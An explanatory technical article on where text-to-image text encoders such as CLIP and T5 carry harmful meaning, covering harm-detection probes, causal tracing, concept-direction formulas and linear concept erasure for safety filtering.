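# How text encoders represent harmful meaning: evidence from editing hidden states and watching the generated images

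## How does a prompt become a picture, and where could harmful meaning sit?

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most have two main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). A second network, the denoiser, turns random noise into an image over many steps, guided by those vectors. Developers train these models largely on images and captions from the open web, and the models can produce violent, sexual or hateful pictures, sometimes from prompts that contain no offensive words.

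Some safety researchers look for the origin of harmful pictures inside the text encoder. They search its internal vectors for a direction associated with harmful content, weaken the vectors along that direction in small steps, and generate a new picture at each step. If harmful meaning has a separate direction, the harm should fade while the rest of the picture stays the same. Whether harmful meaning can have a separate direction depends on how the two networks handle meaning, which is easiest to see by following a harmless prompt through a real model.

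Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022, is old but still the one researchers usually test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *AEIOU* that many studies focus on the v1 family, and they ran their own gradual-suppression experiment on v1.4. We can use the example prompt from CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars".

### From words to vectors

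The text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder first lower-cases the text and splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, keeping common words whole and dividing rare ones into several tokens (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It then adds a start marker and an end-of-text marker, so the ten words about the astronaut become twelve tokens. CLIP works with a fixed length of 77 tokens (*Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking*, 2022), so Stable Diffusion fills the remaining 65 places with copies of the end-of-text token.

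Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Every layer performs two operations:

Ẑ = ATT(Z) + Z

Z′ = MLP(Ẑ) + Ẑ

Z is the table of all 77 vectors, one row per token. ATT stands for attention, the only operation that moves information between tokens. It consists of twelve attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens it may draw on, and adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors to that token's row. One head might carry information from "astronaut" into the row for "riding". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that reworks each row separately. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step.)

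Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of 144 attention heads and twelve MLPs. Because the attention output is itself a sum over heads, Wang and colleagues can write each head's contribution as a separate vector and measure or edit it before it is added to the total.

CLIP's text encoder uses a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. The vector for "horse" can therefore reflect "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse" but not "mars", the prompt's last word. The end-of-text token comes after every word, so its vector can draw on the whole prompt. The vector for "mars" can also draw on all the other words, but nothing in training pushes it to summarise them, because CLIP compares images only with the vector at the end-of-text token. Researchers who want one hidden state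 for the whole prompt therefore usually take the one at that token.

The 65 filler copies come after the first end-of-text token, so each of them can also draw on the whole prompt. *STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier work claiming that these vectors are crucial for image quality and so entangled with one another that nobody can manipulate a single concept in isolation. *Padding Tone* (2025) suggests that they matter less in some models. It replaced the filler vectors with ones computed from an empty prompt, and the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 hardly changed. The six models it tested did not include v1.4, the model considered here, so it is still unclear how much the filler vectors matter in v1.4. An edit that skipped them might leave copies of the meaning in place.

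T5, a text encoder from Google that several newer models use, has no such mask. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) calls its encoder's mask "fully-visible", meaning that every token can draw on every other, in both directions. Even so, a token's output vector usually doesn't carry information from the whole prompt. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, encoded full prompts, kept the output vectors of a few chosen tokens, swapped the rest for blank filler vectors and looked at what the denoiser drew. With T5, the meaning of a word or fixed phrase usually sat in one or two of its tokens. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" produced a dog with no trace of green. Information from one item turned up in another in only about 11% of the pairs they tested, but it could change the meaning when it did. For example, in "a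 pool by a table", the vector for "pool" came to stand for a pool table. CLIP instead concentrated most of the meaning in a single summary token and left the others weak.

What a vector represents also depends on which layer it comes from. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) fed the denoiser vectors from the text encoder's intermediate layers. For prompts that combine several things, the early layers produced the right objects in the wrong relation. "A cake on a cloud" began as a cake decorated with a cloud, and the cake rested on the cloud only at the last layer. With CLIP, the first-mentioned noun tended to appear first, whereas with T5 the order followed the grammar more closely. These experiments used harmless prompts, but the same problem could affect harmful ones. Violence is often a matter of who does what to whom, and a direction found in an early layer may respond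 to the presence of a knife and a person whether or not anyone is being attacked.

After its last layer, the encoder outputs the conditioning embedding, a table of 77 rows and 768 columns. Stable Diffusion v1.4 passes this full table to the denoiser. It does not use the pooled embedding, the single summary vector that CLIP computes to match captions to images, so evidence about that vector does not necessarily apply to what the denoiser receives.

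### From vectors to a picture

The denoiser works on a smaller "latent" grid rather than on pixels, following the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The first half of an autoencoder compresses images into such grids, and the second half expands them back into images. A 512 by 512 pixel image corresponds to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. To generate an image, the program fills the grid with random noise determined by the seed. In each of about fifty steps, the denoiser estimates the noise in the grid and the program removes part of it. The autoencoder's second half then turns the grid into the final image.

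Text enters through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues give the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where the queries Q come from the unfinished image and both the keys K and the values V come from the conditioning embedding, each through its own learned matrix (d is the length of a key). Each patch of the image thus has a query, each token has a key, and the match between them determines how much of the token's value flows into the patch. Softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. A patch where the horse is taking shape will typically put a large weight on "horse".

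Editing a token's vector changes the picture in two ways. It alters the value, which is what the token contributes, and the key, which affects how much weight each patch gives the token. Because the weights add up to one, reducing one token's weight leaves more for the others, including unedited tokens.

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the conditioning embedding stays constant from the first denoising step to the last. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX instead process text and image vectors in a joint attention operation, so the text vectors change as the picture forms. *Padding Tone* found that FLUX's text encoder stored almost nothing about the prompt in the filler vectors, yet these vectors picked up visual information during denoising. Pictures generated from them alone had a similarity of 0.72 to the original picture, compared with 0.46 for pictures generated from blank vectors. In such a model,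 later computation may dilute or partly undo an edit made to the text vectors before denoising starts.

The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised to strengthen the influence of the condition. While training v1.4, the developers withheld the caption 10% of the time, so that the denoiser learned to work both with and without text. At generation it makes two noise estimates at every step, and the program combines them:

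ε̃ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the current latent grid, c is the conditioning embedding, ε(z) is the estimate without the prompt, and s is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with w = s − 1. When s is above 1, the program moves past the estimate made with the prompt, further away from the one made without it. The CompVis example code uses s = 7.5.

The estimate without the prompt does not depend on c, so under this rule an edit that turns c into c′ changes the guided estimate at a given z by s · (ε(z, c′) − ε(z, c)). At the usual setting, this is 7.5 times the change in the denoiser's own estimate. If the seed and every other setting stay the same, any difference between the two finished pictures comes from the edit, but guidance has multiplied the edit's effect at each of about fifty steps.

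### What "harmful" means here, and where it might come from

Researchers in this field count a prompt as harmful because it belongs to a collection that somebody labelled that way, not because it meets a theory of harm. The collection they use most is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built it around content that might offend, insult or threaten viewers or make them anxious. It has seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They acknowledge that judgements about what is inappropriate vary between cultures and people.

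The 4,703 prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion images along with the prompts users wrote for them. They are the prompts behind up to 250 top search results for each of 26 keywords and phrases covering the seven categories, with duplicates removed. Lexica uses CLIP to match search terms against images, so a prompt is labeled "violence" because its picture resembled the search term, whatever the prompt's wording. An automatic text scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

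When Schramowski and colleagues used v1.4 to generate ten images from each I2P prompt, automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. The researchers describe the main classifier as over-cautious, with a false-alarm rate of roughly 9%. Since most images from these "harmful" prompts passed as harmless, I2P is a collection of risky prompts, and a direction computed from it represents harmful meaning only loosely.

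The low toxicity figure also bears on where harmful meaning sits, because if a harmless-looking prompt produces a harmful image, some part of the model must have added the harm. For example, Schramowski and colleagues combined the names of fifty countries with the word "body". More than 75% of the images for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. They trace this to the web data used to train the model, where the same association is common. But CLIP and the denoiser both learned from web data, so we can't tell from these percentages which of them added the nudity.

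Stable Diffusion 2.0 comes a little closer to testing whether the text encoder contributes. Its developers filtered sexual content out of the denoiser's training images but not out of the encoder's, and the model then produced such content less often, but still produced some. The encoder could explain what remained, but so could a filter that missed some images. The comparison is also weak because version 2.0 uses a different encoder from earlier versions.

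*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists methods that change the denoiser as a whole, its cross-attention matrices, the CLIP encoder or the guidance rule. Erasing a concept at any one of these points would not show that the concept is located there, because it has to pass through all of them to reach the picture and can be blocked at any of them.

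### Projection, in two dimensions

Both measuring harmful meaning and removing it rest on projection. Draw a horizontal and a vertical axis on a sheet of paper, and let a hidden state be an arrow from the crossing point to a spot three units to the right and four units up. Suppose the harmful concept direction points to the right. Light from directly above casts the arrow's shadow on the horizontal axis, and the shadow is three units long. That length is the harm score. An arrow leaning to the left would have a negative score. For a hidden state h and a concept direction u, Wang and colleagues compute it as

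score = ⟨h, u⟩ / ‖u‖

that is, multiply the matching coordinates of h and u, add up the products, and divide by the length of u.

Suppression shortens the arrow's horizontal component. At a suppression strength β of 0.5, the tip moves to 1.5 units right and four units up. At β = 1, it is directly above the point where the axes cross, and the score is zero. The arrow's height never changes, so suppression preserves whatever the network encodes along the vertical axis.

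Now suppose a harmless meaning, say "hospital", lies along a line 60 degrees above the horizontal. The arrow's projection onto that line falls from about 5.0 to 3.5 as β rises to 1, although the edit was supposed to affect only harm, so the two meanings are entangled. The arithmetic is the same in the encoder, but with 768 axes, and the direction u comes from comparing the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts.

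### Why measuring is not enough

A high harm score shows that an observer can read something from a hidden state, but not that the denoiser uses it. For example, one head may respond strongly to violent prompts, but later layers may cancel its contribution, or the matrices that produce keys and values may shrink it to almost nothing. The score would then separate violent prompts from peaceful ones very well while having no bearing on the picture. A second concern, raised by Kaplan and colleagues, is that probes (classifiers trained on hidden states) can rely on incidental correlations. A probe might identify harmful prompts by their style or length.

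To test whether the denoiser uses what a hidden state contains, researchers change the state, keep the seed fixed, and see whether the picture changes. Kaplan and colleagues used this approach on 110 prompts whose pictures got an ambiguous word wrong, such as one about bats flying around a baseball stadium that produced baseball bats. They replaced the vectors of the misread phrase with vectors for the same phrase encoded on its own. In one version of FLUX, the share of misreadings fell from 94% to 14%. The encoder's output had contained the wrong sense, and the denoiser had been using it, which a probe could not have shown.

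Interventions can also mislead, since a picture may change just because the denoiser receives vectors unlike any it was trained on. *Padding Tone* took its replacement vectors from the encoder's output on a prompt made entirely of filler, so they stay within the encoder's normal range. Subtracting a direction from a hidden state may produce vectors outside that range.

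## Can harmful meaning be read from the encoder's hidden states?

Researchers can weaken a direction only after they have found one, so measurement still comes first. The most detailed measurements come from AEIOU, a detector that Wang and colleagues built to catch harmful prompts before the denoiser starts work. (In some versions of their paper its name is HiddenGuard.)

### Reading single attention heads

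Harmful and harmless prompts overlap in the pooled embedding, the vector that summarises the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore examined what each of the encoder's 144 attention heads adds to the hidden state. They plotted each head's contribution using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the two directions in which they vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts are mixed together in some plots and fairly clearly separated in others. The heads that best separate violent prompts from harmless ones are not always the best for hate or sexual content.

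AEIOU has a harmful concept direction for each head. It computes a harm score at every head, combines the scores into one, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues used a random 5,000 of their roughly 35,000 prompts to compute the directions and set the threshold, then tested the detector on the rest. With CLIP-L, the encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4, it classified 98.95% of prompts correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 71%, because that share of the prompts was harmless.

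It also worked with far less training data. In these runs half of the training prompts were harmful and half harmless:

| Training prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 91.6% | 1.6% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 1.8% | 95.7% |
| 500 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 96.3% | 1.0% | 96.9% |

The rows may not be strictly comparable, because the mix of harmful and harmless test prompts seems to differ between them. Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt, and the figures imply that about 45% of the test set is harmful for ten training prompts and about 80% for a thousand. Small differences between rows are therefore not very informative, but training on only ten prompts clearly works well.

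Wang and colleagues also ran the detector on one layer at a time, and it did well on many of them. In CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, accuracy was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends. In T5 it was highest in the later layers. The detector used only what the heads in each layer add to the hidden state, not the hidden state accumulated up to that layer, so a weak result for the last layer does not mean that the signal has disappeared by then.

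### What the accuracy means

The harmless prompts are all captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions. Wang and colleagues removed every caption that contained a sensitive word, which left 25,008. The harmful prompts come from very different sources. Excluding those that algorithms produced to evade filters, there are 6,546, and 4,703 (72%) of these are I2P prompts, which people wrote for Stable Diffusion.

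Prompts written for image generators have a recognisable style that photo captions lack. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of illegal activity describes pills and a skull, then continues "highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art". Their example of hate asks for a ghost emoji as a glossy sticker with a white outline, and nothing in its wording is hateful. A classifier could therefore label many of these prompts correctly by detecting the style of art prompts rather than harmful meaning. This is an inference from the make-up of the dataset, but several measured results fit it.

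The detector works with only ten training prompts, five of them harmful. Five examples can hardly cover violence, hate, self-harm and other kinds of harm, so the detector must be using some broad difference between harmful and harmless prompts. That could be a general representation of harm that CLIP learned in training, or it could be a difference in style.

The category of harm also matters little. Wang and colleagues compared a separate direction for each of the seven I2P categories with the single general direction. Accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.7% for violence and from 96.6% to 96.9% for sexual content, and it fell slightly for hate and harassment. Only illegal activity improved much, from 93.4% to 97.3%. They attribute the small gains to words that several categories share, such as swear words, and to uneven data quality. A prompt style shared across categories would also keep the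 gains small.

The labels are also a problem, because most pictures generated from I2P prompts are judged harmless. A detector that gets more than nine in ten of these prompts "right" is recognising which prompts belong to the collection. Schramowski and colleagues found no clear link between the frequent words in the prompts and inappropriate pictures. They labelled a prompt "hard" if at least half of its pictures were inappropriate, so a fairer test might be to separate hard prompts from the other I2P prompts. Both groups come from the same website and are similar in style, so a detector that could tell them apart would be detecting something closer to harm.

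Still, art-prompt style can't be the whole explanation. AEIOU's accuracy was above 95% on every dataset, including 500 prompts from the message board 4chan. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that those prompts were chosen because their syntax matched MSCOCO captions. They aren't written like art prompts, although their insults may be as easy to detect as art-prompt style. Length alone can't explain the accuracy either. The 4chan prompts average 8 tokens and the I2P prompts 20, while MSCOCO captions are about 12 to 15 words long, so a direction that tracked only length would put the harmless captions between the two harmful groups.

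Better evidence comes from short terms, which leave little room for style. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) trained a linear classifier on the text embeddings of such terms. It caught 94.5% of harmful terms it had not seen, but it also flagged 27.0% of safety-adjacent terms (harmless terms on related subjects, such as medical emergencies), compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms. So the embeddings contain a readable signal related to harm, but safety-adjacent terms share part of it. AEIOU's main test was unlikely to reveal this overlap, because removing captions with sensitive words also removed many of the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms.

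Harder tests are available. *OVERT* (2025) contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine safety categories, designed to provoke needless refusals, and 1,785 harmful ones. Running AEIOU on them would show how accurate it remains when the harmless prompts are about similar subjects. *InGuard* (2026), which classifies prompts from encoder embeddings in newer generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, uses a test set graded from 0 to 5 for gore and for pornography. Researchers can use these grades to check whether a harm score rises with severity or only indicates the topic.

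Signs that a prompt is harmful can also be read outside the encoder. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reports that simple linear readouts can recover safety signals from the image generator early in denoising. Finding such signals in the encoder therefore doesn't show that the encoder alone matters.

### What the denoiser can draw from each layer

Diffusion Lens, the method that Toker and colleagues developed, uses the denoiser in place of a classifier. It takes all the token vectors after layer l, including the filler vectors, and applies the normalisation that the encoder normally applies only after its last layer. The denoiser then draws a picture from the result:

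I = Diff(ln(hˡ))

Here hˡ is the table of hidden states after layer l, ln is the final normalisation and I is the image. The method needs no training. The normalisation was essential for coherent pictures.

Toker and colleagues applied this to every fourth layer of two encoders, the 24-layer CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the T5 encoder of DeepFloyd, using four seeds per prompt. Human annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, answered about 66,000 questions on the pictures, such as whether a certain object appeared or had the right colour.

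With T5, a single object usually appeared correctly between layers 4 and 16. An object with a colour took until layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colours took until layers 20 to 24. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, but the less familiar dik-dik, a small antelope, emerged gradually and was accurate mostly in the upper layers. With CLIP, animals emerged less gradually, and the first recognisable picture of an animal already looked much like the final one.

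Later layers could also undo a correct result from an earlier layer. Of the simple prompts that ended in a wrong picture, about 80% had produced a correct one at an earlier layer.

These prompts were all harmless, but the results suggest how harmful ones might behave. If one common word names the harmful thing, the denoiser may be able to draw it from an early layer. AEIOU is most accurate on CLIP's middle layers. If CLIP-L also gets relations right only near its last layer, the detector may be picking up the separate elements of a violent scene before the encoder has combined them.

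An incorrect image generated from an early layer is weaker evidence about what that layer encodes than a correct one. The denoiser was trained on vectors from the end of the encoder, so it may fail to use information that an early layer holds in a different form. A classifier trained on that early layer could still detect the information.

In newer generators, text vectors keep changing after they leave the encoder, which complicates the question. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) applies the same decoding strategy inside the denoiser, to text vectors that have already drawn on a reference image, and finds that filler tokens absorb information from that image. Some recent models use a language model as their text encoder and wrap every prompt in fixed template words. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds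 that these template tokens hold little information about the prompt at the encoder's output. But inside the denoiser, they receive most of the image-to-text attention, and deeper layers rely on them for meaning. In such a model, a reading at the encoder's output would not show where the meaning later collects.

### Which layer decides the picture?

Causal tracing asks which hidden state can rescue a damaged prompt. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the technique from research on language models. They compared three runs of Stable Diffusion:

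1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt as usual, for example one that asks for an object in the style of Van Gogh.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise disturbs the starting vectors for "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the researchers copy the output of one layer from the clean run. If the style comes back, that layer's output was enough to restore it.

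Recovery was measured with the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a caption. The threshold for success was set using human ratings of a small validation set. The captions covered objects, styles, colours and actions, and most followed simple templates, such as a photo of a given object in a given place.

In the CLIP encoder, restoring the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token brought the picture back for all four kinds of attribute. Restoring any other state, including those in later layers, did not. In the denoiser, by contrast, many layers contributed, and the important ones varied between attributes.

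Basu and colleagues then tested the finding with an edit. They changed one matrix in the first attention layer, the one that produces the layer's output, so that "Van Gogh" would give roughly the result that "painting" used to give. The new matrix W is the one that minimises

Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

where W′ is the original matrix, kᵢ is the vector that reaches it for the old phrase, and vᵢ is what W′ produces for the replacement. The number λ controls how strongly the formula discourages changes to the matrix. The solution takes less than a second to compute. Editing the first layer removed styles and objects and updated facts, such as which person the model draws for the president of the United States. The same kind of edit in any of the other eleven layers had no such effect.

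However, these tests used harmless attributes, most of which belonged to a single word or name. Violence may depend on a whole sentence, so it may not have the same bottleneck. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that first-layer edits aimed at nudity reduced it but also damaged unrelated images. They suggest that nudity is a more abstract concept than a style or an object.

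The bottleneck also depends on the encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on more models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They found the single state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses one CLIP encoder, but not in DeepFloyd, which uses T5, or in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders.

### Readable in the middle, decisive at the start

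AEIOU works best in CLIP's middle layers, while causal tracing singles out the first layer. These results are compatible because a classifier works best where information has already been combined, while causal tracing finds where a single repair can still affect all later computation.

Suppose a researcher adds noise to the starting vector for "blood" in the prompt "a surgeon with blood on her gloves". In the first layer, attention begins to carry the noise to the words that follow and to the end-of-text token, and every further layer spreads it. If the researcher restores the first layer's output at "blood", eleven more layers can pass the restored meaning on. If she waits until the sixth layer, the later tokens already contain the noise, and restoring one of them leaves the rest unchanged. This would explain why only the first layer passed the test and why editing a later layer had so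 little effect.

The first layer is a poor place for a classifier to detect harmful meaning. The starting vector for "blood" is the same whether the prompt describes blood on a surgeon's gloves or on an attacker's, although only the second is harmful. The difference becomes easy to read only after attention has combined "blood" with the word for the person. In CLIP, much of this combining happens at the end-of-text token. *SafeGuider* (2025) traced attention in Stable Diffusion v1.4's encoder and found that this token was the main place where information from the prompt collected. This held for every prompt tested, including photo captions and prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

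A word can be necessary for a harmful picture long before any single vector shows that the prompt is harmful. A head in the middle of the encoder can also show harm very clearly even though changing that head alone would do little, because other heads and tokens carry the same information. Later-layer edits failed in causal tracing, but Basu and colleagues changed only one layer's response to one phrase, so a different kind of edit to these layers might still work. Subtracting a harmful direction at many heads could reach many copies of the information at once, provided that the direction captures harm and not the style of the prompts used to find it.

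## How is a direction for harmful meaning computed, and does the choice matter?

Researchers can use several formulas to turn the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts into a concept direction. These formulas can give directions tens of degrees apart on the same prompts.

### From example prompts to a direction

The simplest method averages each group and subtracts:

d = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

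where μ is a group's average hidden state. This mean difference needs no training and works with few prompts, but it contains everything that differs on average between the groups, including the art-prompt style that sets I2P apart from MSCOCO.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how much prompts vary within each group:

u = S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

S is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies among prompts of the same group and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same group differ a lot. The result maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the scores (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, no other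 score separates them better.

LDA does not fix the style problem and may make it worse, because it gives extra weight to a style that hardly varies within each group.

A better remedy is to change the prompts. Park and colleagues had a language model write matched pairs for each category of harm, and averaged the differences:

q = norm( (1/n) Σ (ûᵢ − b̂ᵢ) )

Here ûᵢ is the pooled embedding of a harmful phrase and b̂ᵢ is that of its harmless rewrite, both scaled to length one, and "norm" scales the result to length one as well. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for language models. But an average of differences equals the difference of averages, so apart from the rescaling, q is the mean difference again. Any improvement therefore comes from the prompts rather than the formula,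 and it depends on how good the rewrites are. If they are consistently calmer than the originals, for example, the direction will also include that difference in tone.

All these formulas give one direction per comparison. Harm takes many forms, so some safeguards remove a subspace, meaning a set of several directions. Park and colleagues analyse subspaces of this kind. They place the pooled embeddings of N harmful terms side by side as the columns of a matrix E and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the columns' total squared length they account for. The first k of them form a matrix U, and removing the subspace turns a vector h into

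h − U Uᵀ h

This calculation uses no harmless prompts, so the leading directions may represent something all prompts share. Suppose every harmful term has the vector (5, 1) and every harmless term has (5, 0), so only the second number relates to harm. The leading direction computed from the harmful terms is (5, 1), which is only 11 degrees from the first axis, the one both groups share. Removing it shrinks a harmless vector from length 5 to about 1. Subtracting each harmless vector from its matched harmful vector first would give (0, 1), and removing that direction would leave the harmless vector unchanged. Singular value decomposition also works on pair differences, and Park and colleagues found that a 16-direction subspace built this way disturbed harmless terms less than one of the same size built only from harmful terms.

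### Good for detecting, worse for removing

The difference between the first two formulas is easiest to see with hidden states of only two numbers. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0). Harmful prompts are one unit higher on the first number, on average, and no different on the second. Within each group both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

For example, the second number might track how much red the prompt describes. Harmful and harmless prompts describe the same amount of red on average, but more red also raises the first number, so that number is a noisy sign of harm.

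The inverse of S is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8) and lies about 39 degrees from the mean difference. The second entry is negative because subtracting 0.8 times the redness from the first number cancels much of the noise.

Now remove each direction completely. The projection of (1, 0) onto the LDA direction is (0.61, −0.49), so removing that direction leaves a mean difference of about (0.39, 0.49), which has 62% of the original length. Removing the mean-difference direction leaves none. With bell-shaped distributions and equally large groups, the best classification rates are:

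| | Mean difference, (1, 0) | LDA, (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when classifying by this direction | 69% | 80% |
| Mean difference left after removing it | (0, 0) | (0.39, 0.49) |
| Correct when classifying by what is left | 50% | 59% |

LDA is the better detector, but removing its direction leaves a signal that a new classifier can use. Removing it also makes harmful prompts score 0.49 units higher on the redness number, although the groups started out equally red. If the denoiser used that number, the edit could change the picture's colours for reasons unrelated to harm.

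Researchers who decode brain signals have the same problem when they interpret a classifier's weights. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* notes that a weight may reflect either the signal of interest or noise that the classifier has to filter out. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, which turns the classifier's "filter" into a "pattern" that shows how the signal appears in the measurements. In the example, S times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which removes the redness weight and recovers the mean-difference direction. Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern for an LDA filter is always the mean difference.

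### Does this matter in real networks?

Most direct comparisons come from language models, where researchers try to change behaviour by adding a direction to the hidden states, a technique called steering. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared two ways of computing a direction that separates true statements from false ones, the mean difference and the weights of logistic regression, a standard trained classifier. The two were about equally accurate at classifying the statements used in the steering test. They then shifted the hidden states of false statements along each direction to see whether the model would label the statements true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With directions computed from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic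 regression scored 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

Sadeghi and Becker examined the directions in between as well. They used the family

w = (S + λI)⁻¹ d

where I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the covariance correction is strong. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the mean difference. (With λ = 1, the worked example gives (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from the mean difference instead of 39.) They tested three recent language models on truthfulness and sentiment, and compared all directions at the same side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could win simply by disturbing the model more.

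In all six combinations, detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance. At that setting, a random example with the concept outscored a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions steered better than both. That advantage mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

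The choice of formula matters less when the groups are far apart. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared directions computed by logistic regression and by mean difference in two language models. Where the groups separated well, the two directions were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99. In the one case where the groups overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. CLIP's attention heads differ in how well they separate the groups, so the choice may matter much more at some heads than at others.

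A theoretical argument also supports the mean difference, and it seems especially relevant to harm because the labels are so rough. In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI considers a model that uses a concept somewhat different from the one in the labels. The argument assumes only that the model computes its concept with a linear formula that would predict the labels better than a constant guess. Any such formula gives the harmful group a higher average score, so a push along the mean difference always raises its output. No other direction guarantees this. Suppose the model in the worked example adds the first number to twice the second. That sum is one unit higher on average for harmful prompts, so it helps predict the label. But a push along the LDA direction (1, −0.8) lowers the sum, because it changes it by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

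These results give good reason not to assume that the direction used by an accurate detector is the right one to edit. They don't prove that the mean difference is the best direction to remove from a text encoder, because adding a direction is a different operation from removing one, and a denoiser may not use hidden states the way a language model does.

### What perfect linear erasure requires

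The worked example is a special case of a theorem that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. Linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept from a set of vectors exactly when all classes have the same mean. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on the class mean, and with the usual (convex) measures of error, variation around that average can't reduce the expected error. So no linear classifier does better than a constant guess when the means are equal, but some linear classifier always does when they differ.

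Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. For two classes we can write it as

r(x) = x − d · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀd)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors, d is the mean difference and w is the LDA direction. LEACE therefore uses both directions, w to measure how much to subtract and d to subtract it along. In the worked example, with the overall mean set to zero, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂). It replaces the first number with the value that redness alone would predict. Ordinary projection along the mean difference would set the first number to zero and throw away the part that came from redness. With equally large groups, the average squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for ordinary projection, and both make the means equal.

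*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simpler edit, projecting out the mean difference, is the same as LEACE if the vectors have a mean of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Real hidden states rarely meet these conditions. The mean matters because ordinary projection sets the harm score to zero, whereas LEACE sets it to a value that is normal for the data. If harmless prompts average 2 and harmful ones 3, a score of zero may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive.

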